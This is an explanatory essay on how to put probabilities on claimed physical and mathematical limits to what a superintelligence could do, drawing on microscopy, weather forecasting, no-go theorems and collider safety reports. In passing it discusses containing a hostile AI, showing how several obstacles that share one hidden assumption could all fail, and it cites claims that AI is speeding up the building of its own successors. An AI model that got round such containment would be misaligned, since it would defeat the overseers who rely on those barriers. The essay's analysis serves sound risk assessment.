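# Assigning probabilities to physical and mathematical limits on what a superintelligence could do

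## What a limit claim says and what a probability for it means

People who forecast the effects of very advanced AI often reason from what such a system could not do. They may argue, for example, that a system that could outthink every research institute on Earth would still be unable to send a message faster than light or build arbitrary objects from loose atoms. Such claims inform forecasts about medicine, weapons and economic growth, and estimates of whether people could contain a hostile system. Forecasters mostly take these limits as given and don't assign them probabilities. These claims can be given probabilities like any other forecast, but the probabilities should differ because physics, mathematics and engineering provide very different grounds for belief.

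Calling two things "impossible" can hide a large difference in how well the two claims are supported. The claim that no agent can send a signal faster than light follows from Albert Einstein's special relativity, which physicists have tested for more than a century, together with the requirement that causes come before their effects. Another claim is that no agent can carry out general molecular assembly, which means building a very wide range of stable structures by placing atoms or molecules under programmed control. That claim does not follow from any known law. It rests on the judgement of some chemists and engineers that the obstacles are too great, and others in those fields disagree. Even someone who takes undiscovered physics seriously has more reason to doubt the assembly claim than the light-speed one.

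A limit claim is a statement that no agent, however capable, can do a specified thing with specified resources. Leaving out the resources can make the claim false. For example, "No computer can find the shortest route through 1,000 cities" is false if the computer has unlimited time, because it can try every route. Adding "within a year, for every possible map" makes the claim worth arguing about. The claim must also apply to any agent, however capable, so a statement about what today's chemists or AI models cannot do is not a limit claim.

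A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large organisations of human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, illustrates this standard with an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat such a group, and do it perhaps ten times faster. Because the definition compares the system with people, it sets a minimum level of ability but doesn't specify how far beyond that a system could go.

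### Credence, odds and calibration

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a statement, given what they know. A credence of 99.9% that no agent could signal faster than light describes a person's evidence rather than a chance process in the world, since either some agent could do it or none could. A mathematical conjecture is likewise true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Two well-informed people can hold different credences without either having miscalculated.

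Odds express the same thing as a ratio, the probability that the statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 99% is odds of 99 to 1, and 99.9% is 999 to 1. The step from 99% to 99.9% is smaller in percentage points than the step from 50% to 51%, but it multiplies the odds by about ten. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies odds, so moving from 99% to 99.9% requires evidence that is about ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Most limit claims have credences in this range, where large differences in odds look small as percentages.

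A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true, so that about nine in ten of the statements they give 90% are true. Testing this at 90% takes a few hundred settled statements. Testing it at 99.9% takes many thousands, since only one in a thousand should be false, and nobody has thousands of settled claims about superintelligence. Limit claims are also hard to score because one demonstration refutes them, but no number of years without one proves them. A forecaster who wants a score therefore has to put a deadline on the question.

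Two formulas are commonly used to score forecasts. In both, as written here, a lower score is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true credence.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who gives 90% to a statement that turns out true scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it turns out false, they score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The worst possible score on one question is 1.

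The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the same 90%, the score is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, if the statement is true and −ln 0.1, or about 2.303, if it is false. Larger scores are worse, and the score grows without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong answer.

The choice between the two matters a great deal near certainty but seldom matters much for middling probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 limit claims are scored and exactly one fails. Each of three forecasters gave a single credence to all the claims.

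| Credence given to every claim | Total Brier score | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.080 | 14.65 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 7.91 |
| 99.9999% | 1.000 | 13.82 |

The forecaster at 99.9% had the rate exactly right. The one at 99.9999% expected one failure in a million and was off by a factor of a thousand, yet did only 0.001 worse than the first on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score, the gap was almost six points. A fourth forecaster who wrote 100% for every claim would have a Brier total of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score because of the single failure. Anyone who scores forecasts of limit claims should therefore use the logarithmic rule, or at least report it alongside the Brier score, and should write 100% only for statements on which they would accept unlimited losses.

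### Five kinds of limit

How much credence a limit deserves depends first on what supports it. Most limit claims in AI forecasts rest on five kinds of support.

Some limits rest on physical law, and the standard example is the ban on faster-than-light signalling. The evidence for this ban is experimental, so it would fail only if the law is wrong or incomplete under conditions nobody has tested.

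Other limit claims rest on a proved theorem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This result does not depend on experiment. A proof can contain an error, but that is very unlikely for one that generations of students have worked through. The more serious doubt is whether the theorem applies to what a superintelligence would need to do. For example, it could find out whether one particular program stops without having a method that works for all programs.

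Unproved conjectures are easy to mistake for theorems, and people often cite the two together. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, is the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in its number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition names three of the variables. Much of the evidence for the hypothesis is that able people have looked for a much faster method and not found one. This is evidence about what people have managed so far, and a superintelligence might do better. Genewein and colleagues already mention candidate refutations of the hypothesis, credited to OpenAI and to Anthropic's model Claude, among the feats of current systems. A candidate refutation is far from an accepted one, but nobody can point to a comparable list of candidate refutations for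 relativity.

A limit may also be a number derived from a theory. Under Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release heat equal to at least Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2, or roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A claim based on this figure can be wrong even if the theory is right, because the figure depends on conditions. A colder computer has a lower minimum per bit, and erasing fewer bits lowers the total.

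The last kind of limit claim rests on engineering judgement, as with claims about general molecular assembly. No law, theorem or agreed equation gives a bound, so experts extrapolate from the obstacles facing the methods they know. An engineer who says "impossible" can mean anything from "this would break chemistry" to "I cannot see how one would start". A credence is most useful for this kind of claim because the word alone is so vague.

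### The limits in DeepMind's account

Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They describe it as "certainly bound by some fundamental physical and complexity-theoretic limitations". Complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory problems require. They list fundamental theoretical limits in a table.

The limit they develop at most length concerns learning and comes from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts by giving some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, with more weight on simpler ones. It updates those probabilities as it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can expect more reward than AIXI on average over all those environments, using the same initial weights. AIXI's prediction method also makes the fewest expected errors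 on that average, which limits how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. AIXI is uncomputable, so a real machine can approach its performance but not match it.

The cap is a rather loose guide to forecasting because it holds for an average over all computable worlds. The authors acknowledge that a specialised system can beat AIXI on a narrower set of tasks. They also report the objection that an average over every conceivable world is the wrong measure of usefulness in the actual world. A theorem of this kind can deserve a credence very close to 1 and still leave open almost everything a forecaster wants to know about the next drug or weapon.

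The word "certainly" in their sentence applies to the claim that *some* limits bind. That claim is much safer than any single entry on a list of limits, since it stays true even if all but one of the entries turn out to be false. A forecaster can easily make the mistake of giving one particular conjecture the confidence that belongs to the general claim.

The same authors caution that an AI far more intelligent than humans would not necessarily be able to cure ageing, reshape matter at will with nanobots, upload human brains, build Dyson spheres (structures around a star that would capture much of its light) or return the climate and biodiversity to their pre-industrial state. This is not a limit claim, because it leaves open whether a superintelligence could do these things. The authors also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives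 of AI systems, so their remarks on limits give little support to the hope that the limits are near.

### Two opposed tendencies

Some forecasters think superintelligence is overrated because of limits on what it could do. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, takes a strong form of this view in posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion. He conjectures that intelligence itself has an upper bound, and compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, further work makes little difference. He thinks clever individual humans are close to the bound but have not reached it.

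Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put forward a more moderate form in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He rejected two extremes, that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and that it would add very little. Borrowing a question from economics, he asked what else would run short if intelligence became abundant, and he offered five answers.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
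- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system small errors compound, so an enormous increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
- People impose constraints, through laws, clinical-trial rules and their reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws set limits that appear unbreakable.

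Only some of these are limit claims. The human constraints concern what people will allow, or what a well-behaved AI would decline to do, so forecasting them means forecasting politics. Under physical laws, Amodei listed both the speed of light and the number of transistors that fit on a square centimetre of chip before they become unreliable. The transistor figure deserves much less confidence because it depends on how engineers build chips. In the long run, he expected intelligence to find ways around most of the factors other than physical laws, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, but he expected physical laws to stay absolute.

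Amodei's later essays differ mainly on pace. In a 2024 footnote, he expected AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because the returns to extra intelligence diminish. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he reported that this loop had started and was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he suggested that simulation or analysis by AI may soon replace many slow and costly steps in clinical testing, which would loosen the first constraint on his list. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because of its growing ability to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent the loop from running in full. His definition of powerful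 AI, repeated in January 2026, still included the caveat that such a system may have to wait for the physical world. His estimate of how quickly AI can speed up its own development has changed a lot in two years, and it was always based on a judgement about returns and bottlenecks rather than on a law of physics.

The opposite tendency is to distrust any list of limits that people draw up. Its best-known recent proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people cannot bound in advance what a smarter agent will find. Someone who holds this position can still give the light-speed limit a probability very near 1, because a smarter agent might reach its goal by a route that breaks no known law and that nobody had thought of.

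## Breaking a limit into questions that can each be given a probability

A person can be almost certain of a law of physics and still be unsure whether it would stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from their table of limits which concrete goals are out of reach. To turn a law into a forecast, a forecaster has to state the claim exactly, separate what is possible from what someone will have done by a given date, and then ask what must be true for the law to block the goal.

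### Writing the claim down

A usable claim specifies the agent, the resources it may use, the deadline and the test of success. "AI cannot predict the weather" specifies none of these and could mean at least four different things.

- "Today's AI models forecast the coming week less accurately than the best physics-based models." This is false. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that AI models beat the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common measures, with far less computing.
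- "By the end of 2035, no weather service will issue forecasts that are still useful 20 days ahead, using only the observations it has on the day." This is open. The best AI forecasts that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested stayed useful for about nine days.
- "No description of today's atmosphere, however accurate, would let a model forecast large-scale weather more than two weeks ahead." Meteorologists have long believed something like this, and there is now evidence against it.
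- "No agent, with any instruments and computers, can say a year ahead whether it will rain on a given street at noon, more accurately than the long-run average does." This is probably true, since small errors in a chaotic system keep growing, but nobody has proved it.

The evidence against the two-week limit comes from *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025). For each of 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecast came as close as possible to the weather that had actually followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, where "useful" meant a correlation of at least 0.6 between the forecast and actual departures from the seasonal average.

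These runs show that good starting conditions exist for GraphCast, but Vonich and Hakim found them using the weather that followed, and nobody can yet identify them when the forecast is made. The longer runs needed adjustments so fine that the researchers had to switch to a more precise number format, and real instruments are far less precise than that. When they gave the adjusted conditions to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, errors at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so part of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's own faults.

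Researchers also disagree about what the result means for the real atmosphere. The two-week limit rests on the idea that tiny disturbances grow quickly and spread to large weather systems. AI weather models mostly lack this rapid growth. Vonich and Hakim think this may be because small disturbances in the real atmosphere affect the large scales only weakly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing growth to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The month-long hindcasts should lower a forecaster's credence in the two-week limit, but they are weak evidence about what a weather service will manage by 2035.

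A question should define success as carefully as it defines the deadline. Earlier researchers mostly defined the predictability limit as the time after which two almost identical starting states drift as far apart as two unrelated ones. Vonich and Hakim define it as the time after which adjusting the starting conditions no longer improves the forecast. Two people who disagree about whether the limit is two weeks may only be using different definitions.

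### Possible and achieved

A goal can be possible for centuries before anyone reaches it. The two questions need separate probabilities, which multiply:

P(achieved by year T) = P(possible) × P(found and built by T, given that it is possible)

"Possible" here means that some series of actions, using the resources named in the claim, would reach the goal, whether or not anyone knows what those actions are. A more capable agent is more likely to find them, which raises the second factor, but its capability does not affect whether they exist.

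Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster thinks a goal has a 30% chance of being possible. If it is possible, human laboratories have a 10% chance of reaching it by 2040, and a superintelligence would have a 90% chance. The forecast is then 3% without a superintelligence and 27% with one. More intelligence cannot raise the forecast above P(possible), which is 30% here.

The same separation helps in judging past failures. Suppose someone starts at 50% that a goal is possible and thinks that, if it is, people would have had a 20% chance of reaching it by now. Their failure lowers the probability that it is possible only to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5), or about 44%. If they would have had a 90% chance, the same failure lowers it to about 9%. Decades without success are weak evidence of impossibility if few people tried or the search was very hard. A failed attempt by a superintelligence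 would usually be much stronger evidence.

### The four links

P(possible) is still hard to estimate directly when the main reason for doubt is a law or theorem. It helps to ask what would have to be true for that law or theorem to rule out the goal. Microscopy offers a useful example because the case is well documented and its outcome is known.

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how fine a detail a light microscope can show. Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so a glowing point appears as a blurred spot. Two points merge into one when they are closer together than

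d = λ / (2 n sin α)

where λ is the wavelength of the light, n is the refractive index of the material between the lens and the specimen, and α is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) puts this distance at roughly 200 nanometres for blue light and 350 for red. An *E. coli* bacterium is only about 1,000 nanometres long, so biologists could make out little of its interior.

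A forecaster in 1990 might have considered the claim that diffraction will always prevent people from telling apart two structures 100 nanometres apart inside a living cell. The claim is true only if four conditions hold. The table gives an invented probability for each condition, assuming the ones above it hold.

| Link | In this case | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law or theorem holds in the regime needed | Light behaves as wave optics describes | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
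| The derivation is right | Abbe's formula follows from wave optics | 0.999 | 0.9989 |
| The premises fit this agent | The microscope and specimen meet the formula's assumptions | 0.98 | 0.979 |
| No substitute route reaches the goal | No other kind of instrument can do the job | 0.7 | 0.685 |

The forecaster should give about 69% to diffraction blocking the goal, although they are 99.99% sure of the optics. The product can't exceed the lowest probability in it, which is 0.7 here. Complete certainty about wave optics would add less than 0.0001 to the answer, while raising the last probability from 0.7 to 0.8 would add almost 0.1, so the forecaster should spend time on the last question.

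The remaining 31% has two parts. In about 29% of cases, the first three links hold and the last one fails, so a substitute route exists. In the other 2%, the argument from diffraction fails at an earlier link, and something else might still block the goal. P(possible) is therefore between about 29% and 31%, and this range is the ceiling in the formula for "achieved by year T".

The last link also depends heavily on wording. Electron microscopes use much shorter wavelengths than light microscopes and could already show details this small in 1990, but they are very hard to use on living cells. If the forecaster had left out the word "living", the credence that no substitute route exists would have been zero.

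### How Abbe's limit gave way

The third link, which the imaginary forecaster had given 98%, was the one that failed. In a premise failure, a law or theorem is right but one of its assumptions does not hold in the case at hand. Abbe's formula assumes that neighbouring points glow at the same time and that their brightness is proportional to the light falling on them. These assumptions do not hold for two groups of methods.

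Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann described one of them, stimulated emission depletion (STED), in 1994, and Hell's group demonstrated it in 2000. Biologists attach fluorescent molecules to the structures they want to see. In STED, one laser makes the molecules in a spot glow, and the spot is as wide as Abbe's formula requires. A second beam, which is dark at its centre, switches off the molecules everywhere except in the middle. The width of the part that still glows is

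d = λ / (2 n sin α × √(1 + I/Iₛ))

where I is the peak intensity of the second beam and Iₛ is a constant that describes how easily the molecules switch off. If I is 99 times Iₛ, the square root is 10 and a 200-nanometre spot shrinks to 20 nanometres. The formula has no lower limit. Intense light can damage the specimen, but this is an engineering problem that other ways of switching molecules off may reduce.

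Eric Betzig and colleagues demonstrated a different method in 2006. If only one molecule is glowing inside a blurred spot, it must be near the spot's centre. The error in locating it is Abbe's distance divided by the square root of the number of photons detected, so 100 photons reduce the error tenfold. Betzig's group switched on a few scattered molecules at a time, recorded their positions, bleached them and repeated this until they had a complete picture.

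Researchers who kept Abbe's assumptions improved resolution much less. Structured illumination, which projects a striped pattern of light onto the specimen, could at most double the resolution as long as the specimen's brightness stayed proportional to the intensity of the light.

Physics Today, in *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014), wrote that Abbe's limit "still holds". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote that STED had removed the resolution limit due to Abbe's criterion. The two statements are compatible because Abbe's formula still describes how tightly a lens can focus light but no longer determines how much detail a microscope can show. Someone in 1990 could have correctly bet that the formula would survive and still lost a bet that the inside of a bacterium would stay blurred.

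The history of Abbe's 1873 formula also shows that something can be possible long before anyone achieves it. The laws of physics already allowed STED microscopy in 1873, but nobody published the idea for another 121 years. Making it work then took only six more years.

### Other premise failures and substitute routes

A premise about weather forecasting failed more recently. An old estimate held that forecasting weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but AI models now do it after training on about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today and predict whatever had followed it. Close matches for the whole atmosphere are extraordinarily rare. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how the weather changes from one step to the next, and it can apply what it learned from a storm in one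 region to a similar storm elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that leaving small, fast motions out of the training data slows the growth of errors, but they do not work out how much each factor contributed. The original estimate may still be about right for forecasting by matching days.

A substitute route lets the agent get what it wanted even if the limit and all its premises hold. Near-field microscopes, for example, have no lens and light the specimen through a tiny opening held very close to it. By 1992, Betzig and a colleague had used them to go well beyond Abbe's limit. The microscopes show details of about 20 nanometres, but only at surfaces. Similarly, reversible circuits would avoid Landauer's minimum heat for erasing a bit by not erasing it.

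People often find substitute routes by changing the goal slightly. In a 1989 paper quoted in uvdn7's *What good are impossibility results*, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch observed that most system developers keep trying after someone proves their task impossible. She said this need not be stubbornness, because they have some flexibility in what they want. Similarly, Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* notes that living things do not have to solve the hardest protein-folding problems, since they can use proteins that fold reliably. A forecaster should therefore ask what the agent ultimately wants, which is rarely to beat Abbe's formula for its own sake.

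### What a no-go theorem rules out

Physicists call a proof that something cannot be done a no-go theorem. In *No-Go Theorems* (2021), the philosopher Radin Dardashti analyses such a theorem as a contradiction between a goal, physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them and the theoretical framework of the proof. Sometimes the conflict also involves background facts that physicists are unwilling to give up. At least one of these elements must be rejected, but the proof alone does not determine which. Physicists have often given up the goal because it was the only element they had not yet established.

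His main example concerns symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics the same. Some involve space and time, such as moving an experiment to another place. Others exchange one kind of particle for another. In the 1960s, physicists hoped to merge these two types of symmetry into a larger one, partly to explain why the proton and neutron have slightly different masses. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the two types could coexist but not mix, and most work on the problem stopped.

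From 1971 onwards, three groups working on other questions found a way to mix spacetime and internal symmetries, which physicists now call supersymmetry. In their theorem, Coleman and Mandula had assumed that a Lie algebra represents every symmetry, but this was not one of their five conditions. The three groups used a more general structure, the graded Lie algebra, which mathematicians had introduced in the mid-1950s. None of the groups' first papers mentioned the theorem.

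A forecaster who had checked only the five stated conditions would have missed the assumption that failed. Dardashti therefore thinks the choice of mathematics deserves more attention, since experiments rarely show that only one structure is suitable. Nobody can check all the alternatives, because nobody has a complete list of them. This is a good reason to give the third link a much lower probability than the first, even for a famous theorem with a flawless proof.

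Supersymmetry also shows that a failed premise removes one reason to think a goal is impossible but leaves any others in place. The mathematical obstacle went away, but experiments have so far found no supersymmetric particles.

Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are, at first, "best understood as go theorems", because they show researchers which assumptions to try changing. That is sound advice for someone developing a theory, but a forecaster also needs to know how often changing an assumption works. Dardashti describes several theorems that physicists got around, including one on simulating certain particles on a grid, but he chose them to illustrate his argument, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. He also accepts that a failed search for alternatives makes the original assumption more credible.

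### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to assign the law's probability to the whole chain. In the microscope example, this means saying 99.99% (odds of 9,999 to 1) when the answer is about 69% (roughly 2 to 1). The mistake is easy to make because people usually state the law and the practical conclusion in the same sentence, as in "diffraction means we will never see inside a bacterium".

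Forecasters also go wrong by treating the links as independent. Dardashti notes that although one can change the elements of a no-go theorem separately, changing one usually requires changing others. Suppose two links each have a 10% chance of failing, and the same undiscovered technique would break both. The chance that both hold is then 90%, whereas multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 gives 81%. Conditional credences avoid this error because the second link gets a credence of 1 if the first holds.

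This error is more dangerous when someone relies on several limits at once. They may give each of three obstacles a 90% chance of blocking a hostile AI and conclude that the chance of all three failing is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If all three depend on the same unexamined assumption, that chance could be close to one in ten.

Counting one doubt twice pushes the answer in the other direction. A forecaster in 1990 might have worried that someone would invent a new microscope, and lowered both the third and the fourth link to 0.7 because of it, which would have cut the product from 69% to 49%. A forecaster can avoid this by writing out each doubt and assigning it to one link. A doubt about whether anyone will pay for the research belongs in the "found and built by T" factor and should not lower P(possible). A general allowance for mistakes in the argument can go into the second link or be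 applied to the product, but doing both counts it twice.

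## Allowing for mistakes in the argument

An allowance for mistakes matters most when an argument ends in a very small probability. Suppose a report concludes that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. A reader who wants the chance of the catastrophe itself has to add the cases in which the reasoning is wrong:

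P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A is the statement that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. The second product is the contribution of argument error, which is a flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind the figure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the argument gives one in a billion, that it has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in 100 chance of happening if it is. Then

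P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

This is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second product. If further work lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be one in 100,000. Halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total.

For a limit claim, X is the statement that some agent can do the forbidden thing. The argument's conclusion is usually that this is impossible, so P(X | A) is zero and only the second product remains. The correction barely changes middling probabilities. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a risk goes from 10% to 10.001%. Someone who is 99.9999% sure of a physical law therefore has to account for a small chance that the argument is wrong, which someone who is 70% sure that general molecular assembly is impossible can ignore.

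P(X | not A) is usually the hardest figure to estimate. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so this figure should reflect what the forecaster would believe without the argument. If an election model is the only reason to favour one of two candidates, a fatal bug in the model brings the forecast back to about 50%. But in a lottery with a billion tickets, someone who misunderstands how the draw works still has no reason to favour one ticket over another, so each ticket's chance stays at one in a billion.

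The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and readers should take such reports at face value. In an example where their method raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, a reader with that much doubt would still estimate about one in ten million.

### How often arguments are wrong

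Ord and colleagues drew on several kinds of evidence about error rates, including retractions of published papers. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007) found that journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. They estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions follow misconduct, but 62% of those between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true error rate is probably higher.

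Ord and colleagues suggest that people who estimate risks make about one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. They base this on hospitals, where staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them, and they think risk estimators are more careful than that, though not by many factors of ten. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, and audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

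None of these figures comes from fundamental physics. Hospital staff often have no time to check their sums, and most of the mistakes in the journals were slips in rounding or copying, which need not change a conclusion. One in 1,000 is a reasonable first guess for a single careful paper. A result that thousands of laboratories rely on should have a much lower figure. Mathematical proofs can contain errors too.

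An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To find the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might use Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model then consists of the asteroid's position, speed and mass, together with a decision about which other planets to include. The calculation works out the orbit. The theory and model need only be accurate enough for the question, so Newton's mechanics can serve here although general relativity has replaced it. The probability that the whole argument is sound is

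P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

where T and M say that the theory and the model are adequate, and C says that the calculations are correct.

History offers examples of each kind of failure.

- Theory: Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
- Model: In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
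- Calculation: A search routine in the standard Java software library contained a bug for nine years. It showed up only when the routine searched very large lists.

Castle Bravo is the most worrying of these for a forecaster, because able physicists made the mistake in a dangerous experiment, using a theory they knew well.

These failures correspond roughly to the first three links in the microscope example, so a forecaster who allowed for them there should not allow for them again.

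### The collider safety reports

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and some people have feared that a collision could produce a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could destroy the Earth by converting all the matter it touched into more of itself. Dar, De Rújula and colleagues (1999) put this risk below two in a billion for each year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York, would run. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space. If these produced dangerous clumps, some would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

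Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

Physicists had also made the simpler argument that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same thing even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

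The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, changed more than once, as the law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might do so under certain assumptions. In 2003 a CERN report argued that any such black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed. A leading theorist questioned that process in 2004, and CERN commissioned a new analysis.

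The result was a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, with three layers of argument. First, several different theories predict that the black holes would evaporate rapidly. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail, so a single mistake is much less likely to invalidate the whole argument.

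Ord and colleagues still did not think the safety report settled the question. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from running the machine, then with 6.5 billion people on Earth, the second product in the formula would have to be below 0.00000015. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

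A defender of the LHC could reply that a disaster would take much more than a flaw in the report. Black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly. The theories that predict their formation also predict their evaporation, and if those theories are wrong, there is less reason to expect black holes at all. This reply gives a reason to put P(X | not A) far below 50%, though it does not supply a specific number.

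Johnson suggests that the arguments may have kept changing because the research was aimed at a conclusion chosen in advance. All five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety worked in CERN's theory division, and the CERN physicist John Ellis called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Ellis also said that every new worry came back to the cosmic-ray argument, which would explain why the conclusion outlasted the individual reports. These explanations could both be true. The history suggests that any one collider argument has a fairly high chance of being wrong, since the 1999 assurance lasted only two years, but that there is a much lower chance that all of them were wrong in a way that made the machine dangerous.

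### Refusing zero and one

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the term "Cromwell's rule" for the advice never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The blog post *Cromwell's Rule* (2009) repeats Lindley's illustration that someone who gives zero probability to the Moon being made of green cheese will not change their mind even if whole armies of astronauts return with green cheese. This is because evidence updates a belief by multiplying its odds, so odds of zero stay at zero.

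Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. He prefers to measure belief by the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence can be added together. On this scale 99.99% is 40 decibels and 99.999% is 50. Certainty is infinitely far away, so no finite amount of evidence can reach it. He would not even be certain that a die will show a number from one to six, since it might land on its edge.

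Removing 0 and 1 altogether is awkward because ordinary probability theory needs them. A contradiction has probability 0, and the probabilities of all possible cases add up to 1. Yudkowsky accepts that some standard theorems would need new derivations. Lindley's version avoids the problem by exempting statements that are logically true or false. A forecaster can follow Lindley and still doubt a proof by giving its conclusion a probability of 1 conditional on the proof being sound, and including the doubt in P(not A).

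Philosophers have debated a related rule, called regularity, that anything possible should get a probability above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a defence based on betting. Someone who gives a possible event zero probability should see nothing wrong with a bet that costs them $100 if the event happens and pays nothing if it doesn't, even though they can lose but never win. Critics answer that accepting such a bet is less serious than accepting bets that are sure to lose.

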